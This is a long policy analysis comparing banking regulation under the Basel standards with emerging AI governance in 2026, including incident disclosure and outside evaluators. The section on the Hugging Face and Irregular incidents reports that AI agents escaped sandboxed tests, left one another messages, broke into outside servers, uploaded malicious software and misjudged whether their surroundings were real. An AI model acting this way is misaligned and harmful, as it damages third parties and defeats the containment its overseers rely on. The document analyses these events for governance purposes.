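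The EU's July 2026 amendment delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The deadline for systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for those built into regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendment did not change the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, or the Commission's power to enforce them from August 2026. The delay therefore helps companies that use AI for purposes such as credit scoring much more than it helps model developers such as OpenAI or Google.

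In the United States, the conflict is between the federal government and the states. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. Meanwhile, state laws have become more alike without federal help, as when New York borrowed from California's.

### Early signature, late law, local exemptions

The banking record suggests that governments would sign an international AI standard quickly, because signing requires little of them. They would probably put it into law only years later, after the firms that would bear the costs had a second chance to make their case at home. The laws would likely contain exemptions for whatever each government most wants to protect. In banking, these exemptions covered small companies and government debt in Europe, and mortgage lending in the United States.

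Companies have already followed through unevenly on the Seoul commitments, which sixteen signed on one day. Nine months later, some had produced nothing. Predictable exemptions are also appearing. The EU exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk, which benefits European developers that publish their weights. China's rules don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they don't restrict research. There are also legitimate reasons for these exemptions, as there were for Europe's discount for small firms.

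The timing fits the banking comparison less well. California turned the central promise companies made at the Seoul summit, to publish a safety framework, into a legal duty that took effect about 19 months later, and it added a duty to follow the framework. The EU's law was already almost finished when the companies signed. Legislators could move faster than bank regulators because they did not have to agree on a number. California requires large developers to have thresholds but lets them choose their own, much as if Basel I had let each bank choose its own capital ratio, provided it published the ratio and kept to it. Progress may slow when somebody proposes a common threshold that would stop a particular company from releasing a particular model.

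A nine-year delay would do more damage in AI than in banking. Loans changed little between 2017 and 2026, and the rules agreed in 2017 still make sense. If the compute needed for a given AI ability fell threefold each year, as assumed earlier, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in nine years, and a standard written around the first year's models would be useless by the last year. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to update its technical parts without having 28 legislatures approve every change.

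A review of national AI rules would also need a common standard to compare them against. The Basel Committee can find deviations because it can check whether each country's rule matches a single text. Incident reporting, a likely subject for an early agreement on AI, would also be easy to compare, with a deadline of five days in one place, 72 hours in another, and none in a third. Two government institutes could also test the same model separately and compare their results, which would reveal a lenient examiner that a comparison of laws would miss.

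## What makes firms and governments comply with a standard that has no legal force?

The Basel Committee can give a country a bad grade, but it cannot fine a government or close a bank. Pressure to comply comes from others, who control something a bank or its government wants.

| Pressure in banking | Acts mainly on | What they could lose | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a foreign market | Banks, and governments through them | Branches in New York or London | Access to the EU market |
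| Lenders, rating agencies and investors | Banks | Cheap funding | Business customers, investors and insurers |
| IMF and World Bank assessments | Governments | Reputation, and sometimes a loan | None |
| National supervisors | Banks | Freedom to grow, or the licence itself | The EU's AI Office, and American states |

### A branch in New York

In July 1991 regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had hidden fraud and enormous losses for years. BCCI had its headquarters in London and its main subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, so no supervisor saw the whole group. It had also secretly gained control of a bank in Washington.

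Congress reacted within months by passing the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of December 1991, which requires a foreign bank to get the Federal Reserve's approval before opening an American branch. The Federal Reserve must generally find that the home supervisor oversees the bank's worldwide business as a whole, and it can close the bank's existing offices if the supervisor does not.

A bank can't meet this condition by itself, because its home authorities have to supervise it properly. If it wants to do business in New York, it can only hope or lobby for better supervision at home. No bank from mainland China opened a new American branch under the law until the Federal Reserve approved one in 2007. That approval relied on a weaker test, added later, which requires the home authorities to be working towards proper supervision. ICBC, China's largest bank, passed the full test only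 in 2012.

China had greatly strengthened its bank supervision by then, but it also had its own reasons to do so, including many bad loans. The 2012 decision came days after economic talks between the two governments, so diplomacy may also have influenced it.

The EU's AI Act gives the EU the same kind of leverage over foreign developers, but it applies regardless of whether their home governments supervise them. It therefore puts pressure on OpenAI but not on the US government. If the EU let developers meet some of their duties under the Act by showing that a competent authority at home had already examined the model, American developers would have a reason to want such an authority in the US.

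A government can also use market access to discourage regulation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. The United States, the country with the most attractive market, wanted stricter bank supervision in 1991, but in AI it is home to most of the companies the EU is trying to regulate.

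### Lenders can run, shareholders can't

Banks borrow heavily and for short periods, so they can come under pressure quickly if the firms they deal with lose confidence in them, as Esho and colleagues explain. After several large Japanese financial firms failed in November 1997, foreign lenders soon charged Japanese banks up to about one percentage point more for dollars than they charged other banks, or an extra $100 million a year on $10 billion. *Determinants of the Japan Premium* (Peek and Rosengren, 2001) found that this premium responded much more to concrete government action, such as putting public money into banks, than to announcements. The lenders were therefore putting pressure on the government as well as the banks.

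But lenders often notice trouble late. Moody's rated Silicon Valley Bank's parent company comfortably investment grade until two days before the bank failed in March 2023. Depositors then tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, in one day. Credit Suisse needed rescuing the same month, despite having reported a common equity ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022. Published ratios matter to lenders in ordinary times, but even a good ratio doesn't reassure them once they have stopped believing the bank.

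Mehta's objection that no market continually reprices an AI developer's risk is mostly right, though it slightly overstates how well markets price banks' risk. Investors do reprice AI developers all the time. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot making a factual mistake. Investors worried that Google was falling behind its rivals, which is a risk to shareholders rather than the public.

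The risk to society can be much larger than the risk to shareholders. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its model causes $100 billion of damage, of which courts would make the company pay $5 billion. The expected yearly cost is $1 billion to society but only $50 million to shareholders. That is 0.01% of the company's value, so the share price should hardly move if the chance of an accident doubled.

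Securities filings don't close this gap. A listed company must tell investors about significant risks to their investment, and investors can sue if it misleads them, so a filing may reveal an investigation or a costly incident that the company would rather not discuss. But the company must disclose the risk that a model helps somebody make a pathogen only to the extent that it could lead to lawsuits, new regulation or lost sales.

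Unlike depositors, shareholders also can't demand their money back overnight. They can refuse to invest more, which is a real threat to a company that needs billions of dollars for chips, but they are most likely to refuse when they doubt its profits.

Insurers could charge developers for the risk of harming others, at least where victims can sue, and charge less to those that pass good tests. So far, many seem to prefer avoiding the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, however careful the developer is.

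An AI developer's closest equivalent to a depositor is a business customer. A hospital that gives an AI agent access to its records suffers directly if the agent misbehaves, and it can switch to a rival's model fairly quickly. That gives developers a strong reason to make agents reliable, but it doesn't address harm to people who are not customers.

### Chips, cloud providers and the IMF

Suppliers could cut off a dangerous developer faster than investors could. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have made it easier for foreign data centres to buy advanced American chips if they met security standards. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. Like the 1991 banking law, the rule offered something valuable in return for good practice. Such an offer works only while the buyer needs more chips and the exporting government cares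 more about the security standards than about the sale.

A cloud provider can also switch off a customer's computers within minutes. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so these companies would hurt their own investments by cutting off those developers. They are good sources of records if the law requires them to hand the records over, but they are unlikely to enforce a standard unless the law requires that too.

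The IMF and the World Bank put pressure on governments to comply. Since 1999 they have sent teams to assess countries' financial systems, including how well they are supervised. The assessments were voluntary at first, and the United States did not have one until after the 2007–09 crisis had begun in its mortgage market. In 2010 the IMF made them compulsory for the countries with the most important financial systems. The IMF can also attach conditions to its loans, but this gives it no influence over rich countries that never borrow. An international body that assessed countries' AI oversight with the same tools would have the least influence over the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to influence.

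### Supervisors who can give orders

National supervisors are the only ones in the table whose job is to make banks comply. American law lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find a problem, their agency can order changes, fine the bank or remove its managers. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The limit lasted until June 2025.

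Supervisors don't always use their powers. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings against it when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had found many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. Esho and colleagues list supervisors' failure to act among the main lessons of recent crises.

Congress had tried to limit this discretion in 1991. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally close it within 90 days, whatever they think of its prospects. The rule did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, because the bank's accounts did not yet show most of its bond losses. Automatic rules like this one depend on an accurate measure, which makes them hard to copy in AI.

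### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, try to combine market access with outside assessment. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI and set up an International AI Organization (IAIO).
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with developers.
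3. The IAIO checks each country's rules and oversight, and certifies the country if they meet the standards. It does not certify companies or models.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling those countries AI chips and other specialised inputs.
5. After some notice, enforcing these bans becomes a condition of certification.

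The last step gives each country a reason to enforce the standard. Suppose Canada, Japan and Brazil hold certificates, and Brazil keeps buying from an uncertified country because the goods are cheap. Brazil would lose its own certificate, and Canada and Japan would have to restrict trade with it. Sanctions usually fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost of enforcing them. Under this scheme, a country that didn't enforce them would face trade restrictions itself, and the other members could spare it only by acting together.

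If national regulators oversee developers, governments also do not have to expose their companies' secrets to foreign inspectors. A poorer country without expert staff could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies as a service.

No banking body both grades countries against a shared standard and decides the consequences. The Basel Committee publishes grades but leaves the consequences to others. The Federal Reserve makes its own judgments about foreign supervision, which apply only to the US market.

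Other industries come closer, and Trager and colleagues borrow from them. An international organisation sets aviation standards and audits countries, but the United States also makes its own assessments. In January 2014 the American aviation regulator downgraded its rating of India's safety oversight, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained its earlier rating in April 2015, which was fast compared with Basel III.

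The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The IMF paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that being on the "grey list" reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Most countries on the list have been small or poor. The United States has never been on it, even though the task force's 2016 review gave it the lowest grade for its rules on identifying who owns companies.

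Size is the main difficulty with the IAIO as well. If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban goods whose supply chains involve American AI, which by now would include a large share of everything made using software. They would not do this, and the American government would know it. The current administration is also opposed in principle. Its delegation to a February 2026 summit in India promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

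Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group could start and admit others later. It could usefully practise certifying its own members, but without the United States or China it would have little to threaten anyone with.

The import ban would be hard to enforce in any case, because customs officers can check where a car was made but not which AI model helped design its brakes. Restricting chips and online AI services would be much more practical, since both come from a limited number of companies that keep records of their customers.

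### From fines to promises

The European Commission now has the strongest formal powers over frontier developers. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from them. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Office can require access to the model, including its source code, and test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer for refusing access or giving false information.

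Maximum fines vary greatly by jurisdiction. The last column compares each with the annual sales of a hypothetical $40 billion-a-year developer.

| Rules | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in sales |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 13 or 39 minutes |
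| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year | 16 seconds |
| White House accord | None | None |

Even a $1.2 billion fine might not deter a developer that expected a model to earn far more. The Commission's power to withdraw the model is the greater threat, because withdrawal would stop sales. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months, and withdrawing an American company's model would probably start a trade dispute. The American fines are too small to matter by themselves, but they may still work through publicity, since a lawsuit by a state attorney general would worry customers and investors.

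The federal government relies on promises. The president published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Later accounts list SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in its place. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies accepted internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

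The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

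These are useful steps, but a company could take all of them without changing how it builds models. It writes its own minimum standards, whereas Basel I's signatories had a common figure of 8% to meet. It also chooses its own auditor, who has no deadline for finishing. The three developers planning an industry standards body would also use it to certify auditors.

The accord could gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might be able to sue a firm that advertised its compliance while ignoring its promises. The White House is also considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

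An executive order from June 2026 is also voluntary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that it encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. In September a coalition of campaign groups asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing these models, and argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see it before writing a law. Secret reviews may catch dangerous models, but they don't give foreign governments a standard to check or copy.

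### What can an outside evaluator see?

Developers mostly decide when evaluators get access. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that they usually grant it one release at a time, under a confidentiality agreement. Some gave METR broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, sharing their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and a good deal of private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of waiting for a release, which is closer to how bank supervisors work. The companies still decided which private information METR could publish.

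In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four groups. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its access in unusual detail and says they do not amount to employee-level access.

| | American bank examiner | Transluce at OpenAI |
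|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Statute | An agreement with the company |
| Who decides what the examiner sees | The supervisory agency | OpenAI |
| Length of stay | As long as the agency wants | Six weeks, with a more complete assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Who chooses the staff | The agency | Transluce, but OpenAI must approve them |
| Publication | Most findings stay secret | A public report, after OpenAI has asked for redactions, with nothing on models used only internally |
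| Power to order changes | Yes | None |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, apart from computing and office space. It can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused, so the public may learn more about refusals from Transluce than it would from a bank examiner. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it cannot publish results about internal models, which are the systems that current laws cover least.

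Talking to staff is the most contested point. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who approaches them, unless the company approved that employee in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

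OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen access over time. It has legitimate secrets to protect, including messages that a rival would want to read. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for running the pilot voluntarily and thinks it may well satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's promise. That seems a fair reading of the terms.

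A bank examiner reads a bank's records partly to find questions that nobody at the bank would suggest. An evaluator who sees only the tests and meets only the staff that an AI company has chosen can check the company's answers, but is much less likely to find a problem that the company has missed or prefers not to mention.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and another outside evaluator, which were investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July.

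OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the three had done.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that OpenAI's description of their dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly.

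Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither side has published the messages. The accounts may also be partly compatible, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an investigation. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who deal with evaluators now have grounds to be more careful about what they say, so evaluators will learn less.

Banking law protects employees from dismissal if they tell a federal banking agency about a possible violation, and a bank can't cite customer confidentiality or trade secrets to keep its records from examiners. California's AI law also protects safety staff who report a serious danger, but only if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Legislators could add approved outside evaluators to that list and legally bind them to secrecy, as bank examiners are,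 so that employees could speak to them freely without exposing the company's secrets to its rivals.

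## Do crises rewrite the rules, and would AI incidents?

Bank regulators have made many of their rules after something went wrong. A fair test of whether crises drive reform must also include reforms that no crisis prompted and crises that led to no reform. Esho and colleagues give most of the dates below.

| Shock | What the Basel Committee did | Time to agreement | Time to legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
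| Herstatt fails, June 1974 | Concordat on who supervises which bank, 1975 | 1 year | Never binding |
| Latin American debt crisis, August 1982 | Basel I, July 1988 | 6 years | 10 years |
| Regulators close BCCI, July 1991 | Minimum standards for supervising international banks, 1992 | 1 year | Never binding |
| Financial crisis, from August 2007 | Quick fixes to Basel II, July 2009 | 2 years | 4 years |
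| Same crisis | First part of Basel III, December 2010 | 3 years | 5 to 11 years |
| Same crisis | Last part of Basel III, December 2017 | 10 years | 15 years |
| Euro area debt crisis, 2010–12 | No change to the weights for government debt | – | – |
| Covid-19, March 2020 | Delayed the last part of Basel III by a year | Under a month | – |
| Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, March 2023 | No new capital or liquidity minimum by March 2026 | – | – |
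| None | Capital for trading losses, January 1996 | 3 years | 5 years |
| None | Basel II, June 2004 | 5 years | 8 years |
| None (a scheduled review) | Larger interest-rate shocks for supervisors' checks, July 2024 | 7 months | 2 years |

The last column counts time up to the date the Committee set, which many countries missed. For reforms without a crisis, the count starts at the first published proposal, which makes them look somewhat faster.

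Banking rules can change without a crisis. Basel I had ignored trading losses, and the Committee proposed a capital requirement for them in 1993, almost two years before a rogue trader brought down the British bank Barings. Crises also don't always lead to reform. In 2012 Greece made private holders of its bonds give up more than half of their face value, although the rules had let banks give such bonds a risk weight of zero. The Committee reviewed that weight for years and announced in December 2017 that its members could not agree on a change. Esho and colleagues list at least 15 episodes of market stress since the 2007–09 crisis, most of which did not change the capital standard.

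The record better supports the narrower claim that large increases in required equity have come after crises that threatened big banks in several countries at once. Both main reforms made in calm times, by contrast, let banks use their own models. The quickest agreements were the ones that cost banks least. The Committee needed only a year to agree on who supervises whom, and under a month to postpone a rule.

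### What the 2007–09 crisis changed

Basel II let a bank meet the 8% minimum capital requirement with common equity equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets. The rest could include debt that absorbed losses only after the bank failed. No international rule set a minimum for cash and other liquid assets, so a bank could finance long-term loans with money it had to repay within days.

The Committee's first changes, in July 2009, raised the capital required for complex securitisations and trading. Esho and colleagues call these "quick fixes". The first part of Basel III followed in December 2010. It raised the minimum for common equity from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%, for a total of 7%. A bank whose common equity falls into the buffer may keep operating but must limit its dividends and bonuses.

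Basel III also introduced a liquidity coverage ratio:

$$\frac{\text{high-quality liquid assets}}{\text{net cash outflows over 30 days of stress}} \geq 100\%$$

The rule assumes that depositors would withdraw a set share of each kind of deposit within the 30 days. For uninsured deposits from ordinary companies, the share is usually 40%, so a bank with $100 of these deposits needs $40 of liquid assets, ignoring any cash coming in. A second ratio requires stable funding over a year, to stop banks from relying on borrowing that falls due just after the 30 days.

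| What the old rules had missed | Changed by 2010 | Finished later | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little common equity | Higher minimum and buffers | Extra buffer for the largest banks, 2011 | In force |
| Too little cash | Two liquidity ratios | Details, 2013 and 2014 | Largely in force |
| Understated trading risk | Quick fixes | Full rewrite, 2016 and 2019 | Not yet in force in the EU, UK or US |
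| Understated risk in banks' own models | Leverage ratio as a backstop | Output floor, 2017 | In force in the EU, but not yet in the UK or US |

Investors and others had lost faith in banks' risk-weighted ratios at the height of the crisis, but the output floor, the reform that deals most directly with that problem, came nine years later. The Committee had hoped to agree on it by the end of 2016 but needed another year because members disagreed about its level. By then the public had stopped paying attention, and each percentage point mattered a great deal to some countries' banks.

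### Did the reforms work?

Large international banks raised their common equity from under 10% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to 14.3%, and they also improved their funding. Hernández de Cos reports that the share of liquid assets rose by 55% between 2012 and 2025, to 21%, and that stable funding rose by almost 40% relative to banks' exposures. Banks that started out weak improved the most, as one would expect if the rules had caused the improvement.

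That evidence is good but not conclusive. Investors had also just learned how dangerous thin capital was and would have pressed the weakest banks hardest even without a new rule. Many banks met the 2019 requirements years early, which could mean that they took the rule seriously or that investors were already demanding more. Hernández de Cos relies largely on the Committee's evaluation of its own work, and concedes that market prices provide weaker evidence for the liquidity reforms than for the capital reforms.

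Banks came through the pandemic well, but governments were supporting their borrowers and central banks were lending freely, so the pandemic tested the banks and that support together.

Higher capital requirements do not appear to have caused the lasting cut in lending that the industry feared. Some banks lent less when their requirements rose, but better-capitalised banks and non-banks filled at least part of the gap, and over several years banks with more capital tended to lend more. Banks' cost of capital fell after Basel III, and it fell most at banks that started with low capital ratios. The case for the reforms does not require them to have caused all of the improvement.

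### Two failures in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had put much of its customers' money into long-term government-backed bonds. Such bonds hardly ever default, so the risk weights require banks to hold little or no capital against them, but they lose value when interest rates rise. By the end of 2022, the bonds that SVB intended to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a gap nearly as large as its equity of about $16 billion.

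Congress had loosened the American size thresholds in 2018, after lobbying by SVB's chief executive and others. The Federal Reserve then relaxed its rules for banks of SVB's size. SVB was exempt from the liquidity ratio, could leave unrealised losses on some bonds out of its regulatory capital, and would not have faced the Federal Reserve's stress test until 2024.

The old rules might not have saved SVB. The Federal Reserve's review estimated that SVB would have fallen 9% short of the full liquidity requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, so supervisors would have had an earlier warning. But even the old capital rules ignored losses on bonds held to maturity, and the stress-test scenarios of the time assumed falling interest rates. The run was also far faster than the liquidity ratio assumes. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for another $100 billion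 the next morning, together about 85% of deposits.

Credit Suisse is a harder case for the standard because it met the requirements. Its customers withdrew about 138 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of 2022, after years of scandals and losses. When the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS in March 2023, the bank's reported capital ratio was roughly double the Basel minimum and main buffer combined.

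One of its weaknesses was already known in 1978, when the Committee warned in a paper that combined accounts show how much capital a group has but not which part of the group holds it, so a strong subsidiary can hide a thinly capitalised parent. Esho and colleagues say the warning has some relevance to 2023. The Swiss government has since proposed that UBS's parent bank fully back its foreign subsidiaries with its own capital.

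The international standard has barely changed in response. In March 2026, three years after the failures, Hernández de Cos was still listing the liquidity ratios, deposit insurance and access to central bank loans as topics to explore. There is a reasonable argument for changing so little, since both banks were badly run and supervisors already had powers they didn't use. But authorities also contained the panic within days, which removed much of the pressure to change anything.

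### How rules loosen

Esho and colleagues blame short memories for part of this history. After a long quiet period, bankers and officials come to believe that new technology, such as better risk models, has brought the old dangers under control. Banks pay the costs of a rule every year and can add them up, but nobody can point to the crisis that the rule prevented.

The United States raised its size threshold eight years after setting it. In December 2025, the Bank of England lowered its estimate of the capital that British banks need from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. American regulators followed in March 2026 with a package that would reduce the largest banks' capital requirements.

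Regulators can loosen a rule without having forgotten the crisis that prompted it. Rules written in a panic can be too strict or badly designed, and the Bank of England gave reasons for its loosening, including better measurement of risk. A useful test is whether regulators can say what they have learned since they wrote the rule. A long period without failures is not enough to justify loosening it, because the rule may have prevented them.

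### How AI models entered other companies' systems

In 2026 AI developers had what might have been their first regulatory crisis. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to see whether its models could break into software. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

The agents got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they exploited flaws in a server that supplied software packages, reached the internet through it and left one another messages on it. Almost all the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones. They then looked for answers on other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code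 on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI moved quickly after its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, connecting the two events the next day and disclosing its role on 21 July. But an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant, so they had the server rebuilt and testing resumed. OpenAI says its current monitoring, had it been running, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. As with SVB, people inside had seen part of the problem and had not acted on it.

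Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the testing company Irregular's environment was connected by mistake.

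Irregular had also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google. It later said that breaches at all four developers, including Anthropic, were part of the same issue, and that it told them in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Since Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July, the other developers probably learned of their own incidents because Anthropic had looked for incidents.

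| Developer | Models entered outside systems | Developer found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | From 9 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| Meta | May | Late July | August |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |

The time between discovering an incident and telling the public ranged from about a day to seven weeks. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, Google would have had to disclose its incident in August. But California's law might not have applied, because it covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, although a separate provision covers models that deceive their developers.

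Fast disclosure made the early accounts less accurate. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had reasoned in a biased way about whether its surroundings were real and had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Constantin is right that so many developers had incidents at once because they relied on a single supplier that made a mistake, much as many European banks relied on AIG. But that mistake does not explain why a model uploaded malicious software to a public registry.

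Nobody yet knows how common such events are. In late September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies investigating. Tens of thousands is an alarming number, but most of these incidents may be minor. By then, Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four it already knew of.

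### Which responses did the incidents cause?

| Response | Evidence that the incidents caused it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic reviews its tests, from 23 July | Documented: Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it |
| Anthropic pauses some testing and training and sets rules for outside testers, July–August | Documented |
| OpenAI pauses some training and extends its monitoring, by 26 August | Documented, though OpenAI also cites the abilities of its coming Astra model |
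| Both companies arrange outside investigations | Documented |
| Senators negotiate a safety bill, September | Partial: campaigners cited the incidents, but senators had other reasons too |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body, September | Sequence only |
| White House accord, 29 September | Sequence only |

The companies moved much faster than the Basel Committee ever has on a rule with real costs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared a month after the first disclosure. It asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to seal off the environment, check that each task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits and monitor its actions in real time. This works like a small private standard spread by contract, but it binds only Anthropic's partners, and Anthropic can change it.

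OpenAI came under pressure to explain the first incident within days of it happening. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for information on 24 July, and the full technical report took another month. OpenAI's measures did not prevent another agent from escaping its training environment in September.

In the US Senate, the mood changed within weeks. A bipartisan bill was gaining momentum on 10 September (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). But *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) found no consensus and a president opposed to regulation.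 By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked Senator Mark Warner's own safety bill.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the president signed the White House accord the same week. The incidents may well have helped bring about the accord, but we can't tell from the timing alone. The standards body grew out of Hassabis's proposal, and The Straits Times linked the companies' work on it to rising public fears. Those fears also followed warnings from researchers who had resigned.

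It is too early to conclude that the incidents will produce no American law. Congress passed a law five months after BCCI, about 15 months after the debt crisis began and almost two years after Lehman Brothers failed. By early December 2026, fewer than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Each of those laws followed large losses or a threatened bailout, whereas the AI incidents did limited damage to people outside the industry.

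### Why waiting for a crisis is riskier in AI

AI changes too quickly for a ten-year reform. Anthropic's September assessment was already comparing Mythos 5 with two newer models. In a simulated version of the incident, the newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Rapid development therefore helps developers fix problems, though it also creates new dangers.

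Banking can tolerate slow reform partly because central banks can act quickly. Within three days of SVB's failure, American authorities had guaranteed all its deposits and offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value. Mehta concedes that AI has no equivalent. There is a partial substitute while a model runs only on its developer's computers. For example, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and the software registry removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour. Neither step would work once a model's weights were public.

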